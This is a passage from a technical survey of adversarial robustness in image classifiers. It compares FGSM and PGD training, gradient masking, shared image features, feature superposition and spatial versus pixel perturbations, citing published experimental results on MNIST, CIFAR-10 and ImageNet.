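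FGSM training doesn't always collapse. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM on Caltech256, a set of photographs, ended with near-zero accuracy under 10-step PGD at ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A Swin transformer, a different kind of image network, stayed stable up to ε = 12 when it was only fine-tuned with FGSM. At ε = 16, the gap between FGSM and PGD training became much larger.

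### Sign disagreement before and after a collapse

Golgooni and colleagues also compared the signs of FGSM and 10-step PGD perturbations, using a network trained on FGSM without random starts. The signs differed for 17.58% of pixel values in the epoch before the collapse and 48.53% in the epoch after. The paper doesn't restate the dataset or ε for this test, but its main experiments used CIFAR-10 and an ε of 8/255.

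For perturbations of ±ε, these shares correspond to similarities of 0.65 and 0.03. These are close to the 0.70 and 0.07 that Gomes found for intact and collapsed FGSM-trained networks, although the two studies measured different things.

The same test included a version of FGSM that left the 40% of values with the smallest gradients unchanged. Its signs differed from PGD's on 6.49% of all values before the collapse and 28.66% after. Subtracting these percentages from the full FGSM figures gives the share of differing signs that came from the small-gradient values.

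| Pixel values | Signs that differ before | Signs that differ after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 49% |
| Largest 60% of gradients | 11% | 48% |
| Smallest 40% of gradients | 28% | 50% |

Before the collapse, the weakest gradients were about two and a half times as likely to have the wrong sign, as the theory predicts, since small entries flip first. After the collapse, even the strong gradients matched PGD's signs hardly more often than chance. Small gradients may start the collapse, but it affects the whole image.

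A third method, MultiGrad, computes gradients at three random points and changes a pixel value only if all three signs agree. Its disagreement with PGD rose only from 11.48% to 12.82%, which Golgooni and colleagues took as evidence that it resembles PGD in some ways. But if the signs were random, all three would agree a quarter of the time, and half of those would differ from PGD's sign, giving 12.5% disagreement. MultiGrad's low figure after the collapse could therefore mean that it left most of the image unchanged.

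### Penalising curvature and misalignment

If FGSM training fails because the gradient changes too much within the ball, a penalty on that change should help. Huang and colleagues added one to FGSM training in 2020:

L(x + εv) + λ · ‖∇L(x + εv) − ∇L(x)‖₂.

Here v is the sign pattern of the original gradient and λ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, curvature along the FGSM direction rose sharply at the same time as accuracy under PGD fell.

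The MNIST networks were trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.2. The penalised networks were more accurate than PGD-trained ones under FGSM, max-norm PGD and Euclidean PGD, but one attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation succeeded with slightly smaller changes against them than against the PGD-trained networks. The max-norm PGD test used only ε = 0.1, well below the usual 0.3. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs took 106 minutes with the penalty and 214 with 20-step PGD.

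Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, instead rewards a high cosine similarity between gradients at different points in the ball. A network can reduce the length in Huang and colleagues' formula by making all its gradients smaller, even if they turn just as much. Cosine similarity ignores length, so under GradAlign the gradients have to turn less, though neither penalty counts sign flips directly.

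GradAlign works particularly well at large bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, Golgooni and colleagues report 28.9% accuracy under attack for GradAlign and 19.3% for their own method, which zeroes small gradients. At 8/255, the two were almost equal. But GradAlign is slow because its penalty requires backpropagating through a gradient. In their timings, 30 epochs took 88 minutes for GradAlign, 23 for FGSM with a random start, and 124 for 10-step PGD.

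Mehouachi and Jabari explain why alignment helps under a Euclidean bound. They look for a perturbation that points in the same direction as the gradient at the perturbed image. If the gradient doesn't turn along the first step, that step already satisfies the condition, and further steps have nothing to correct. They prove that repeated steps settle on such a perturbation if

2ε‖H‖ / ‖∇L(x)‖₂ < 1,

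where ‖H‖ measures the size of the second derivatives. The limit becomes harder to meet as ε or the curvature grows, or as the gradient shrinks.

*SORA* avoids most of the extra computation these penalties require. FGSM training already computes the input gradient for the attack, then backpropagates again from the perturbed image to update the weights. Extending that second pass back to the pixels gives another input gradient with little extra computation. *SORA* tracks the cosine between the two gradients, called PertAlign. During one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, while the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825.

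The method then uses the two gradients to choose the step size. Let g be the gradient before the step, g′ the gradient after it and p the sign pattern of g. The loss rises at rate ‖g‖₁ at the beginning of the step and pᵀg′ at the end. If the rate changes steadily, the loss peaks at a step size of

α / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁),

where α is the step already taken. In the example with loss s · t(1 − t), the final rate is −s, so the formula halves the step and lands on the peak. In practice, *SORA* replaces α in the numerator with a small constant, caps the result, applies it to the next batch and varies the step size randomly across pixels.

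On CIFAR-10, the calculated step size stayed at its maximum except in a few early batches. It kept changing on PathMNIST, which contains medical images, not handwritten digits. A PathMNIST model trained with ordinary FGSM had 0.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of attacks, while one trained with *SORA* had 35.5%.

The closest direct evidence that reducing curvature makes FGSM and PGD perturbations more similar is the similarity of 0.77 that Gomes reported for CURE. Neither Huang and colleagues nor *SORA* compared the final perturbations from the two attacks.

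### Low similarity as a sign of gradient masking

A collapsed network is a case of gradient masking. Researchers usually look for three signs of this: attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them, PGD with no limit on ε still fails on some images, or a larger ε doesn't lower accuracy. Gomes added a fourth sign, a large gap between single-step and stronger attacks.

Mądry and colleagues report an example of the first kind of test using gradients from another network. Their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 90.9% of images correctly under FGSM with its own gradients, but only 60.9% when the perturbations came from a PGD-trained network with the same architecture. An attacker without access to the network's weights therefore did much better than one who used them to run FGSM.

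Such tests give mostly yes-or-no results, and attacks without gradients can take a lot of computation. Gomes extended a brief mention in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and proposed FGSM–PGD similarity as a measure of how severe the masking is that requires less computation. Among the tested networks, those with lower similarity tended to have a larger gap between their accuracy under FGSM and their accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. Similarity between successive PGD steps worked about as well.

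A low similarity score isn't enough to identify masking, because ordinary networks also score low. The standard ResNet-18, trained for 100 epochs, scored 0.064, and the collapsed FGSM-trained network scored 0.067. PGD reduced both networks' accuracy to 0%. Their results differed more clearly under FGSM, which lowered the standard network's accuracy from 97.5% to 43.0% but the collapsed network's only from 78.0% to 73.0%. This is still a difference of degree, since a 43-point gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy would look suspicious in a network claimed to be robust.

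Gomes recommends comparing a network with a robust one of the same architecture, because scores vary between architectures. That makes the measure more useful for checking a proposed defence than for examining an arbitrary classifier.

FGSM and PGD perturbations can also be similar because both attacks use the same misleading gradients. Adversarial Interpolation had a similarity score of 0.45, far above the standard networks, and kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39.0%. PGD without any limit on ε still failed on 4.0% of images, which is another sign of gradient masking.

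High similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations does not show that a network is robust. The two attacks produce identical perturbations on the logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, and almost all of them succeed.

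## Image features that different attacks exploit

Local linearity explains why FGSM and PGD might produce similar perturbations on one network, since both follow the same gradient. It doesn't explain why perturbations would be similar for attacks that use no gradients, or across separately trained networks. The image's features offer another explanation. A classifier recognises a 7 by features such as its top bar, so a successful attack probably has to weaken those features or add features of another digit. Perturbations from different attacks and networks should then look alike because they change the same strokes.

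### Averaging perturbations over 270 networks

Menn and colleagues tested this idea on 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. They made ten copies of each photograph with slight random noise and attacked every copy on each of 270 networks with varied architectures. For each photograph and attack, they averaged the 2,700 results into one perturbation. They used three gradient attacks: the basic iterative method; the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that still produces a wrong label; and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary of a linear approximation.

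Averaging over networks and noisy copies raised the cosine similarity between different attacks' perturbations of the same photograph from 0.13–0.31 on a single network to 0.43–0.64. These figures are averages over the 200 photographs and count only pixels inside the object's outline. The similarities were nearly as high without the noisy copies, so most of the increase came from averaging over networks.

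The averaged perturbations looked like faint negatives of the object, an effect Menn and colleagues call masking. They inverted the perturbations from the basic iterative method and showed them to 48 people, who picked the right class out of 20 about 81% of the time. A network outside the 270 networks classified single-network perturbations with accuracy little better than the 5% expected from guessing, but reached 38% to 56% on averaged ones.

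Averaged perturbations from Square Attack and the one-pixel attack also showed negatives of the object. The samples were small (40 and 10 photographs) because a single averaged one-pixel perturbation took about 80 hours to compute. Still, shared image features can explain this resemblance, while a shared gradient method can't, because neither attack uses gradients.

Menn and colleagues also applied only the part of each averaged perturbation inside the object's outline, which lowered average accuracy from 82% to between 32% and 37%. The part outside the outline covered a slightly larger area but lowered accuracy only to between 61% and 69%, so changes to the object matter more than changes to the background. The test is weaker evidence about recognisable features, because it did not separate the features inside the outline from one another.

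### Why one perturbation hides the pattern

According to Menn and colleagues, people can't see these features in a raw perturbation because gradients are noisy and each network learns only some of the useful features.

Attacks on two classifiers can target the same stroke but produce dissimilar perturbations if each classifier has learned to use only part of the stroke. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in a stroke always have the same brightness. One linear classifier gives the left pixel a weight of 2 and the right pixel 0, and another does the reverse. They give the same output for every training image, but their gradients are perpendicular. A Euclidean attack erases ink from the left pixel for the first classifier and from the right pixel for the second. Both perturbations weaken the same stroke, but their cosine similarity is 0. Averaging them spreads the change over both pixels, so the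 stroke becomes visible in the result.

However, much of what averaging removes seems to help the attack. Menn and colleagues computed raw perturbations on one network, ResNet-50, and applied their signs at ε = 0.02. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 83% to 0%, but the average accuracy of three other networks fell only from 81% to 63%. The averaged perturbations, computed without any of these four networks, reduced the accuracy of all four to between 10% and 17%. Much of a raw perturbation's success on its own network therefore comes from patterns that look like noise to people but are largely specific to that network.

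### Visible and invisible features on MNIST

Features are easier to see in MNIST perturbations. Menn and colleagues trained 101 networks with the same architecture and different initial weights, attacked 100 of them and used the last for testing. Even perturbations from a single network showed recognisable shapes. The table gives the share of perturbations that the test network classified as the original digit. Guessing would give about 10%.

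| Attack | One network | Averaged over 100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 18% | 57% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 46% | 44% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 68% |

Some averages also contained shapes from other digits, such as a blurred 4 in a perturbation of a 1. The study gives no cosine similarities for MNIST. It also didn't test FGSM, although the basic iterative method closely resembles PGD.

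The worst perturbation for the logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s looks meaningless to people, but it can still contain a visible feature, so it is not necessarily a counterexample. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot et al., 2017) reports that the weights of a linear classifier trained on the same task had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. That visible difference therefore accounts for about 30% of the weights' squared length, and other patterns account for the rest.

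They then scaled the difference between the averages to a Euclidean length of 4 and used it as the perturbation. The digits stayed readable, and some had a faint "ghost" of the other digit.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

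Computing this perturbation requires only the training images, so its success can't come from the quirks of one network. All four classifiers evidently rely to some extent on the places where average 3s and 7s differ, though the convolutional network relies on them least.

Schott and colleagues designed a classifier whose perturbations make more sense to people. It contains ten generative networks, one per digit, and each looks for the version of its digit that best fits the image. Call the best version of digit c G_c. Apart from a penalty for unusual versions, the score for that digit is

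−‖G_c − x‖₂² / (2σ²),

where σ is a fixed number. If the best versions change smoothly with the image, the gradient of the wrong digit's score minus the true digit's score is

(G_c − G_y) / σ².

The image x cancels out, so the most efficient small change fades out the model's drawing of the true digit y and fades in its drawing of the wrong digit c. This moves the image towards something a person would also read as c.

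The experiments fit this derivation. Schott and colleagues collected the smallest Euclidean perturbation that any attack found for each digit, and many of the perturbed images looked halfway between two digits. The median perturbation length was 2.3. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues it was 1.4, and the perturbations were clearly visible but made little sense.

One of the attacks moves the image directly towards a drawing of the wrong digit, so its perturbations would look meaningful anyway. But their median length was 2.7, compared with 2.4 for DeepFool with estimated gradients, so the meaningful appearance probably doesn't depend on that attack. Schott and colleagues judged the images by eye. The model also kept only 8% accuracy under max-norm attacks at ε = 0.3, so meaningful perturbations under one norm don't guarantee robustness under another.

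### Thresholds and the pixels worth attacking

In the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the thresholding filters in the first layer determine which pixels an attacker can usefully change. The three active filters have different thresholds, and a pixel whose value can't exceed the lowest threshold has no effect on the network.

Suppose for illustration that the lowest threshold is 0.4. The table shows what an attacker can do to that filter at ε = 0.3.

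| Original pixel | Allowed range | Gradient at the original | Changes that affect the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.3 | Zero | None |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | Zero | Brightening above 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Can be non-zero | Brightening or darkening |
| 1 | 0.7 to 1 | Can be non-zero | Darkening |

A typical digit's 640 or so background pixels are then useless to the attacker, leaving about 144 useful ones. Changing each of those by 0.3 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 3.6, while changing all 784 pixels would give 8.4. Any max-norm attack on this network can succeed only by changing the strokes and their edges, so two attacks may produce similar outlines because no other pixels affect the network's output.

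FGSM and PGD can perturb the pixel at 0.2 differently. FGSM may leave it unchanged because the loss gradient for that pixel is zero at the original image. PGD's random start raises the pixel above 0.4 one time in six, and PGD can then follow the nonzero gradient there.

Later layers adapt too. The output layer has very unequal biases for the ten digits, probably because attacks can fake some digits more easily, so the network needs more evidence before predicting them. The thresholds also help explain why an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount easily fools this network, because turning a black pixel white takes it past any useful threshold.

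### Perturbations that carry over to other networks

If attacks exploit features of the image, a perturbation computed on one network should often fool another. Mądry and colleagues found that the gradients of two standard MNIST networks, which differed only in their initial weights, were somewhat correlated. When they trained both networks on FGSM examples instead, the correlation was much weaker, and FGSM examples from one fooled the other less often.

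Goodfellow and colleagues tested how well adversarial examples transfer between a standard maxout network and one trained on FGSM examples. Examples made on the standard network had a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, and examples made on the adversarially trained network had a 40.9% error rate on the standard one. The adversarially trained network made slightly more errors on the standard network's examples than on its own (17.9%), which is a mild sign of gradient masking.

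These rates probably understate how much two standard networks share. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the predictions of twelve maxout networks. This average misclassified 87.9% of FGSM examples computed on only one of the networks, compared with 91.1% of those computed on all twelve. Their explanation is that all these networks resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. The radial basis function network fits this explanation less well. When it and a maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 54.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for softmax regression and the maxout network.

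PGD's extra steps can also make a perturbation transfer better to another network. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues attacked one standard network and tested the examples on a separately trained copy. The copy kept 32.9% accuracy on the FGSM examples but only 6.6% on the PGD examples. Its accuracy was 27.5% on FGSM examples computed on the copy itself. This suggests that PGD's corrections to the FGSM direction exploited more than the first network's quirks.

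Successful transfer doesn't require matching perturbations, however. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far MNIST digits were from the decision boundaries of two networks. Along the adversarial direction, the first boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. The perturbations had length 5, far more than enough to cross both boundaries. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions towards digits of other classes, so transfer at a generous bound is a poor measure of how precisely two attacks agree.

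### Many adversarial directions for one digit

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations could fool a network on the same digit. Under a linear approximation of the loss, k perpendicular steps can each have a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient. Each step then raises the loss by 1/√k as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. More such directions exist when a smaller increase in loss is enough to change the label.

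| Networks | Directions that fool the first network | Directions that also fool the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

These are averages per digit at a Euclidean length of 5. The successful directions formed a continuous region. Random combinations of them fooled the first fully connected network 99% of the time and the second 89%.

If 44 perpendicular directions are equally aligned with the gradient, each has a cosine of 0.15 with it. Two perturbations can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0 and still exploit the same gradient. This may help explain how PGD runs from different random starts can be nearly perpendicular yet reach similar losses. However, the construction uses a Euclidean bound, and Tramèr and colleagues left the max-norm version open.

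Tramèr and colleagues also built a dataset on which adversarial examples fail to transfer. When linear and quadratic classifiers were trained on ordinary 3s and 7s, more than 60% of the adversarial examples made for each model also fooled the other. Tramèr and colleagues then changed two central pixels in each image so that their values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear classifier can't use this pattern, but a quadratic one can multiply the two values and identify the digit from the sign of the product.

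After training on the altered digits, both classifiers were still easy to fool, but perturbations that fooled one didn't fool the other. Ordinary gradient steps fooled the linear classifier, and sign changes in the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Fooling both required combining the perturbations. Training on the same images is therefore not enough for perturbations to transfer, because the classifiers must also learn overlapping features.

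### Features stored in overlapping directions

Recent work looks for the shared features inside the network. A layer represents an image as a vector, and a feature corresponds to a direction in that vector's space. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, some directions must overlap. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. Reading feature j from the hidden vector gives

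aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. Raising 50 features by 0.1 each adds 0.5 to feature j if each overlaps with it by 0.1.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the number of features stored.

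*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derived the best perturbation for a linear network that squeezes many classes through a narrow layer. PGD's perturbations matched it with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match alone is weak evidence about overlap, because the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD should find it in any linear network.

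In other experiments, when the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions and all 1,000 attacks failed. An attack counted as successful only if it left the input's true class unchanged. Attacks transferred more often between separately trained networks that arranged their features similarly. The transfer rate was 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated and 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement every time.

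Evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as small patches, and trained it on CIFAR-10. They checked whether overlap between class directions predicted how a perturbation changed the scores of classes other than the true one and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In the two-dimensional case, all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, which accounts for part of the strong correlation.

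This bears on MNIST because it also has ten classes, and the network of Mądry and colleagues has 1,024 units before its output, more than enough for ten perpendicular class directions. However, a trained network may use only some of these dimensions, and earlier layers may store many more than ten features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and conclude that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common or necessary the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. They also cite a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues in which adversarial training sometimes increased the estimated number of features.

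### Where the explanations conflict

The three explanations make different predictions about when perturbations should be similar.

| Comparison | Shared gradient | Visible image features | Overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD at a larger ε | Less similar | Little change expected | No definite prediction |
| Attacks without gradients | No prediction | Similar after averaging | Similar if they exploit the same overlaps |
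| Separately trained networks | Similar only if their gradients are | Similar after averaging | Similar if they arrange features alike |
| One raw perturbation | Follows the gradient's signs | Part of the object, hidden by noise | Mixture of many unrelated features |

The effect of ε supports the shared gradient as an explanation for similar perturbations better than it supports shared image features. In Gomes's CIFAR-10 measurements, doubling ε lowered the similarity of FGSM and PGD perturbations on every network, although the features of the photographs stayed the same. Visible features are also a poor explanation for the similarities of 0.06 and 0.07 on standard networks after long training. Both attacks fooled those networks on many of the same photographs, so two attacks can succeed on the same object without closely matching perturbations.

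The explanations based on visible features and overlapping directions differ on the role of the apparent noise in a perturbation. Menn and colleagues think the noise hides the part of the perturbation that matters. Gorton and Lewis think the noise is the attack itself, acting on features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. The ResNet-50 results support Gorton and Lewis on the attacked network, where the unshared part of the perturbation did much of the damage. The averaged perturbations support Menn and colleagues on other networks. Both can be right if a perturbation combines a pattern that many networks respond to with one that works mainly on the network it was made for.

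Gorton and Lewis also found a large difference between FGSM and PGD inside a ResNet-18. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activity into a limited number of features, and counted the active features in 100,000 images per condition. In the last stage, FGSM images activated 1.02 times as many features as unaltered images, and PGD images 2.8 times as many. In the first layer, FGSM had the larger effect, at about 1.3 times as many features compared with 1.1 for PGD. They attribute PGD's larger effect in the last stage to interference that builds up from layer to layer. The feature counts can't rule out another explanation, that PGD pushes images further past the decision boundary.

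## How far spatial perturbations resemble pixel perturbations

Subtracting the original digit from a rotated, shifted or bent copy gives a perturbation of 784 numbers, which one can compare with FGSM's. The resemblance depends mainly on how freely the attack can move each pixel. A flow field with no smoothness limit should match FGSM's signs along the edges of the strokes, but a shift or rotation of the whole digit has too few parameters to do so.

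### Shifting a row of pixels

Take a row of six pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), and shift it right by a quarter of a pixel. Each new pixel gets three quarters of its value from its old position and one quarter from the pixel to its left, so the row becomes (0, 0, 0.75, 1, 0.25, 0). The perturbation is

(0, 0, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0).

A small shift to the right changes only the edges of the stroke, because everywhere else a pixel and its left neighbour have the same value. At a sharp edge, a shift of Δ pixels changes the brightness by Δ, for shifts of up to one pixel. A shift of 0.3 pixels therefore already reaches the customary limit of ε = 0.3.

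ADef, the deformation attack by Alaifari and colleagues, typically far exceeds that bound. The largest change at any pixel averaged 0.75 on one standard MNIST network and 0.77 on another. When ADef made a network classify a 9 as a 4, a movement of 0.57 pixels changed the most affected pixel by 0.55, close to the one-to-one rule. On two ImageNet networks, movements of nearly 0.6 pixels produced maximum changes of only about 0.2, because neighbouring pixels usually differ less in photographs.

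Very small movements stay inside the max-norm ball. A network that withstands every perturbation at ε = 0.3 must also withstand any flow field that moves pixels only horizontally, by at most 0.3 pixels. If pixels can also move vertically, the guarantee covers only about 0.16 pixels in each direction, because the two changes can add up.

### The perturbation from one flow step

Let g_p be the input gradient at pixel p, and let s_p be the slope of the image's brightness there, a pair of numbers for the horizontal and vertical directions. If the attack moves the point from which pixel p reads its value by a small displacement v_p, the pixel changes by s_p · v_p. The loss then changes by approximately

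Σ g_p (s_p · v_p).

The gradient of the loss with respect to v_p is therefore g_p s_p, the same product that ADef uses to build its flow field. A plain gradient step of size η, with no smoothness penalty, sets v_p = η g_p s_p. The resulting pixel change is

δ_p = s_p · v_p = η g_p ‖s_p‖².

The squared slope is never negative, so the pixel's change has the same sign as its gradient, as it does under FGSM. In flat areas, the slope is zero, so the pixels don't change. If one edge is twice as steep as another, its pixels change four times as much for the same gradient.

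Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, use a step that resembles FGSM even more closely. They rescale the gradient of each displacement to a fixed length α but keep its direction. Starting from the unmoved image, this would give

δ_p = α ‖s_p‖ sign(g_p),

which is FGSM's sign pattern multiplied by the steepness of the image. Their attack actually starts from a random flow field, so the formula describes its steps only roughly. They limit displacements to about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10. That is enough to exceed the usual pixel bound of 8/255 wherever neighbouring pixels differ by more than about 0.1.

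Bilinear interpolation complicates the derivation because its slope can jump at a pixel's original position, where the flow field starts. In the six-pixel row, the slope at the second pixel is 0 on its left and 1 on its right. Sampling from the right brightens the pixel, but no movement can darken it. Clipping also prevents FGSM from darkening it, so the two attacks still match at this pixel.

Spatial and pixel perturbations can differ on a line one pixel wide, such as (0, 1, 0), where moving the sampling point either way darkens the middle pixel. If darkening that pixel lowers the loss, an attack that uses the slope on only one side will still move the sampling point and lower the loss, though a later step can move it back.

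### Three attacks on one row

The table compares three attacks on the six-pixel row, using an invented gradient and a linear loss. FGSM uses ε = 0.3 and clips the result. The free flow can move each reading point up to 0.3 pixels left or right, while the shift moves the whole row by a single amount within the same limit.

| Pixel | Original value | Gradient | Clipped FGSM | Free flow | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
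| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |

FGSM raises the loss by 0.36, the free flow by 0.21 and the shift by 0.09. The free flow makes the same changes as FGSM at the edges but can't brighten the outer background pixels. Its cosine similarity with FGSM is 0.71. The best shift, to the left, has a similarity of only 0.35, partly because it darkens pixel 4 against the gradient.

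On a real digit, the flat background lowers these scores. Suppose 200 of the 784 pixels of a black-and-white digit lie at equally sharp edges, and the gradient's signs are evenly split. A free flow that matches clipped FGSM at every edge pixel would score √(200/784), or about 0.51, over the whole image. A flow based on unrelated signs would score about 0.25. Computing the similarity over only the edge pixels would separate the two cases better, with scores of 1 and 0.5.

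These figures come from a derivation, and measurements on trained networks could differ. Alaifari and colleagues report how much their deformations change the pixels, but not how similar those changes are to those made by FGSM.

### Smoothness, rotation and translation

The free flow in the table reads pixel 2 from the right and pixel 3 from the left, so their displacements differ by 0.6 pixels. With Xiao and colleagues' weight of 0.05, the smoothness penalty for this flow would be 0.12, more than half of its gain, while the shift would have no penalty.

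A stronger penalty makes the displacements of neighbouring pixels more similar. Pixels with large gradients then influence how their neighbours move, and some neighbours change in the wrong direction, as pixel 4 does under the shift.

ADef's results on photographs fit this account. Alaifari and colleagues smoothed the flow fields by different amounts when attacking an ImageNet network. Without smoothing, ADef succeeded on 99% of images with an average maximum displacement of 0.53 pixels. With the strongest smoothing, it succeeded on 68%, even though the average maximum displacement rose to 1.17 pixels and the average maximum pixel change rose from 0.16 to 0.37.

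For small rotations and translations, every perturbation is a combination of three fixed patterns, one for the angle and one for each shift. If FGSM's signs are unrelated to these patterns, the best combination typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.06, or √(3/784), with FGSM's perturbation before clipping. The attacker can still choose the movement that raises the loss most, but the signs of the resulting perturbation may match FGSM's at the digit's edges little more often than they would by chance.

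For larger movements, the local slope no longer predicts the change in pixel values. For example, shifting the six-pixel row right by two pixels gives the perturbation (0, 0, −1, −1, 1, 1).

### Does protection carry over?

In the MNIST tests by Engstrom and colleagues, max-norm training gave no protection against spatial attacks, as it should have if spatial and pixel attacks exploited the same weaknesses. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely orthogonal, meaning that one doesn't bring the other. This conclusion concerns accuracy and doesn't show that the perturbations are perpendicular as vectors.

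Their attacks also used movements far larger than those that fit inside the max-norm ball, so the result is compatible with a close match between FGSM and a small, free flow step.

The table shows MNIST accuracy in Sun and colleagues' tests, averaged over several attack strengths. The whole-image transformations include rotation, translation and scaling.

| Training | PGD | Flow fields | Whole-image transformations |
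|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.4% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| PGD examples | 98.4% | 38.2% | 12.8% |
| Both spatial attacks together | 0.2% | 27.6% | 78.8% |

PGD training helped only against flow fields, as one would expect if only flow fields can follow the pixel gradient closely. Spatial training removed the little resistance the standard network had to PGD. ADef training also failed against PGD, possibly because deformations leave flat background unchanged, so the network never learns to tolerate changes there.

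Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, tested the features that PGD-trained networks rely on. They trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 that other researchers had altered so that only these features remained useful for classification. These networks withstood PGD better than networks trained on the original images but did worse under rotations and translations, even when their architectures were designed to handle such movements. Part of the loss may reflect weaker classification in general, because a ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.8% to 84.8%.

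### Combining spatial and pixel attacks

An attacker can also move the digit and then change its pixels. Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD on rotated and shifted images and found that the drops in accuracy from the two attacks roughly added together. They took this as further evidence that spatial and pixel attacks are orthogonal.

Additive damage is weak evidence that spatial and pixel perturbations differ, because the combined attack gets the full budget of each. Even two identical perturbations would add up. On a linear loss, applying an FGSM step of 0.15 twice raises the loss twice as much as applying it once.

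*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* uses a fairer test, in which the attacker splits one budget, with a share β going to rotation and translation and the rest to a max-norm attack. At β = 0.5, for example, the attacker can rotate the image by up to 15°, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and change each pixel by up to half of ε. The attack tries random rotations and translations, runs the pixel attack on each resulting image and keeps the result that is worst for the model.

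Against a linear classifier, splitting a budget between two norm-bounded pixel attacks does no better than using the stronger attack alone. If the full attacks would change the classifier's score by A and B, spending a fraction β of the budget on the first and the rest on the second changes it by at most βA + (1 − β)B, which can't exceed the larger of A and B. The paper proves that mixing pixel changes with movement can do better than either alone, even against a linear classifier.

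The experimental results are consistent with the theory. The paper trained networks against both attacks and compared the split attack with one that uses whichever single attack works on each image. On MNIST, accuracy was 83.8% when the attacker had to choose one attack and 62.6% when it could mix them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 65.7% and 56.0%. Mixing max-norm and L1 attacks on CIFAR-10 made much less difference, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Movement therefore helps the attacker in a way that a second pixel attack doesn't, and the larger total budget can't explain this.

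In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) let the attacker use the full pixel budget and the full spatial budget together, arguing that people can't distinguish the resulting images from ones that were only moved. Their attack finds the worst of 300 rotations and shifts, then runs 40 steps of PGD on the moved digit. They trained MNIST networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed images. The table shows accuracy with the smallest penalty they tested.

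| Perturbations used in training | PGD | Rotation and translation | Worse of the two | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | 95.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Rotation and translation | 0.2% | 96.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Worse of the two | 95.2% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 49.2% |
| Both combined | 95.1% | 93.1% | 91.5% | 71.4% |
| Random choice of PGD, movement or both | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.5% | 68.6% |

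A network trained on whichever attack was worse for each digit resisted either attack well on its own, but it classified barely half of the digits correctly when the attacks were combined. Its training included no digits that were both moved and altered by pixel changes. The true accuracies under combined attacks could be even lower, because the movement that does the most damage alone may not do the most damage when combined with PGD.

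### The trade-off between the two kinds of robustness

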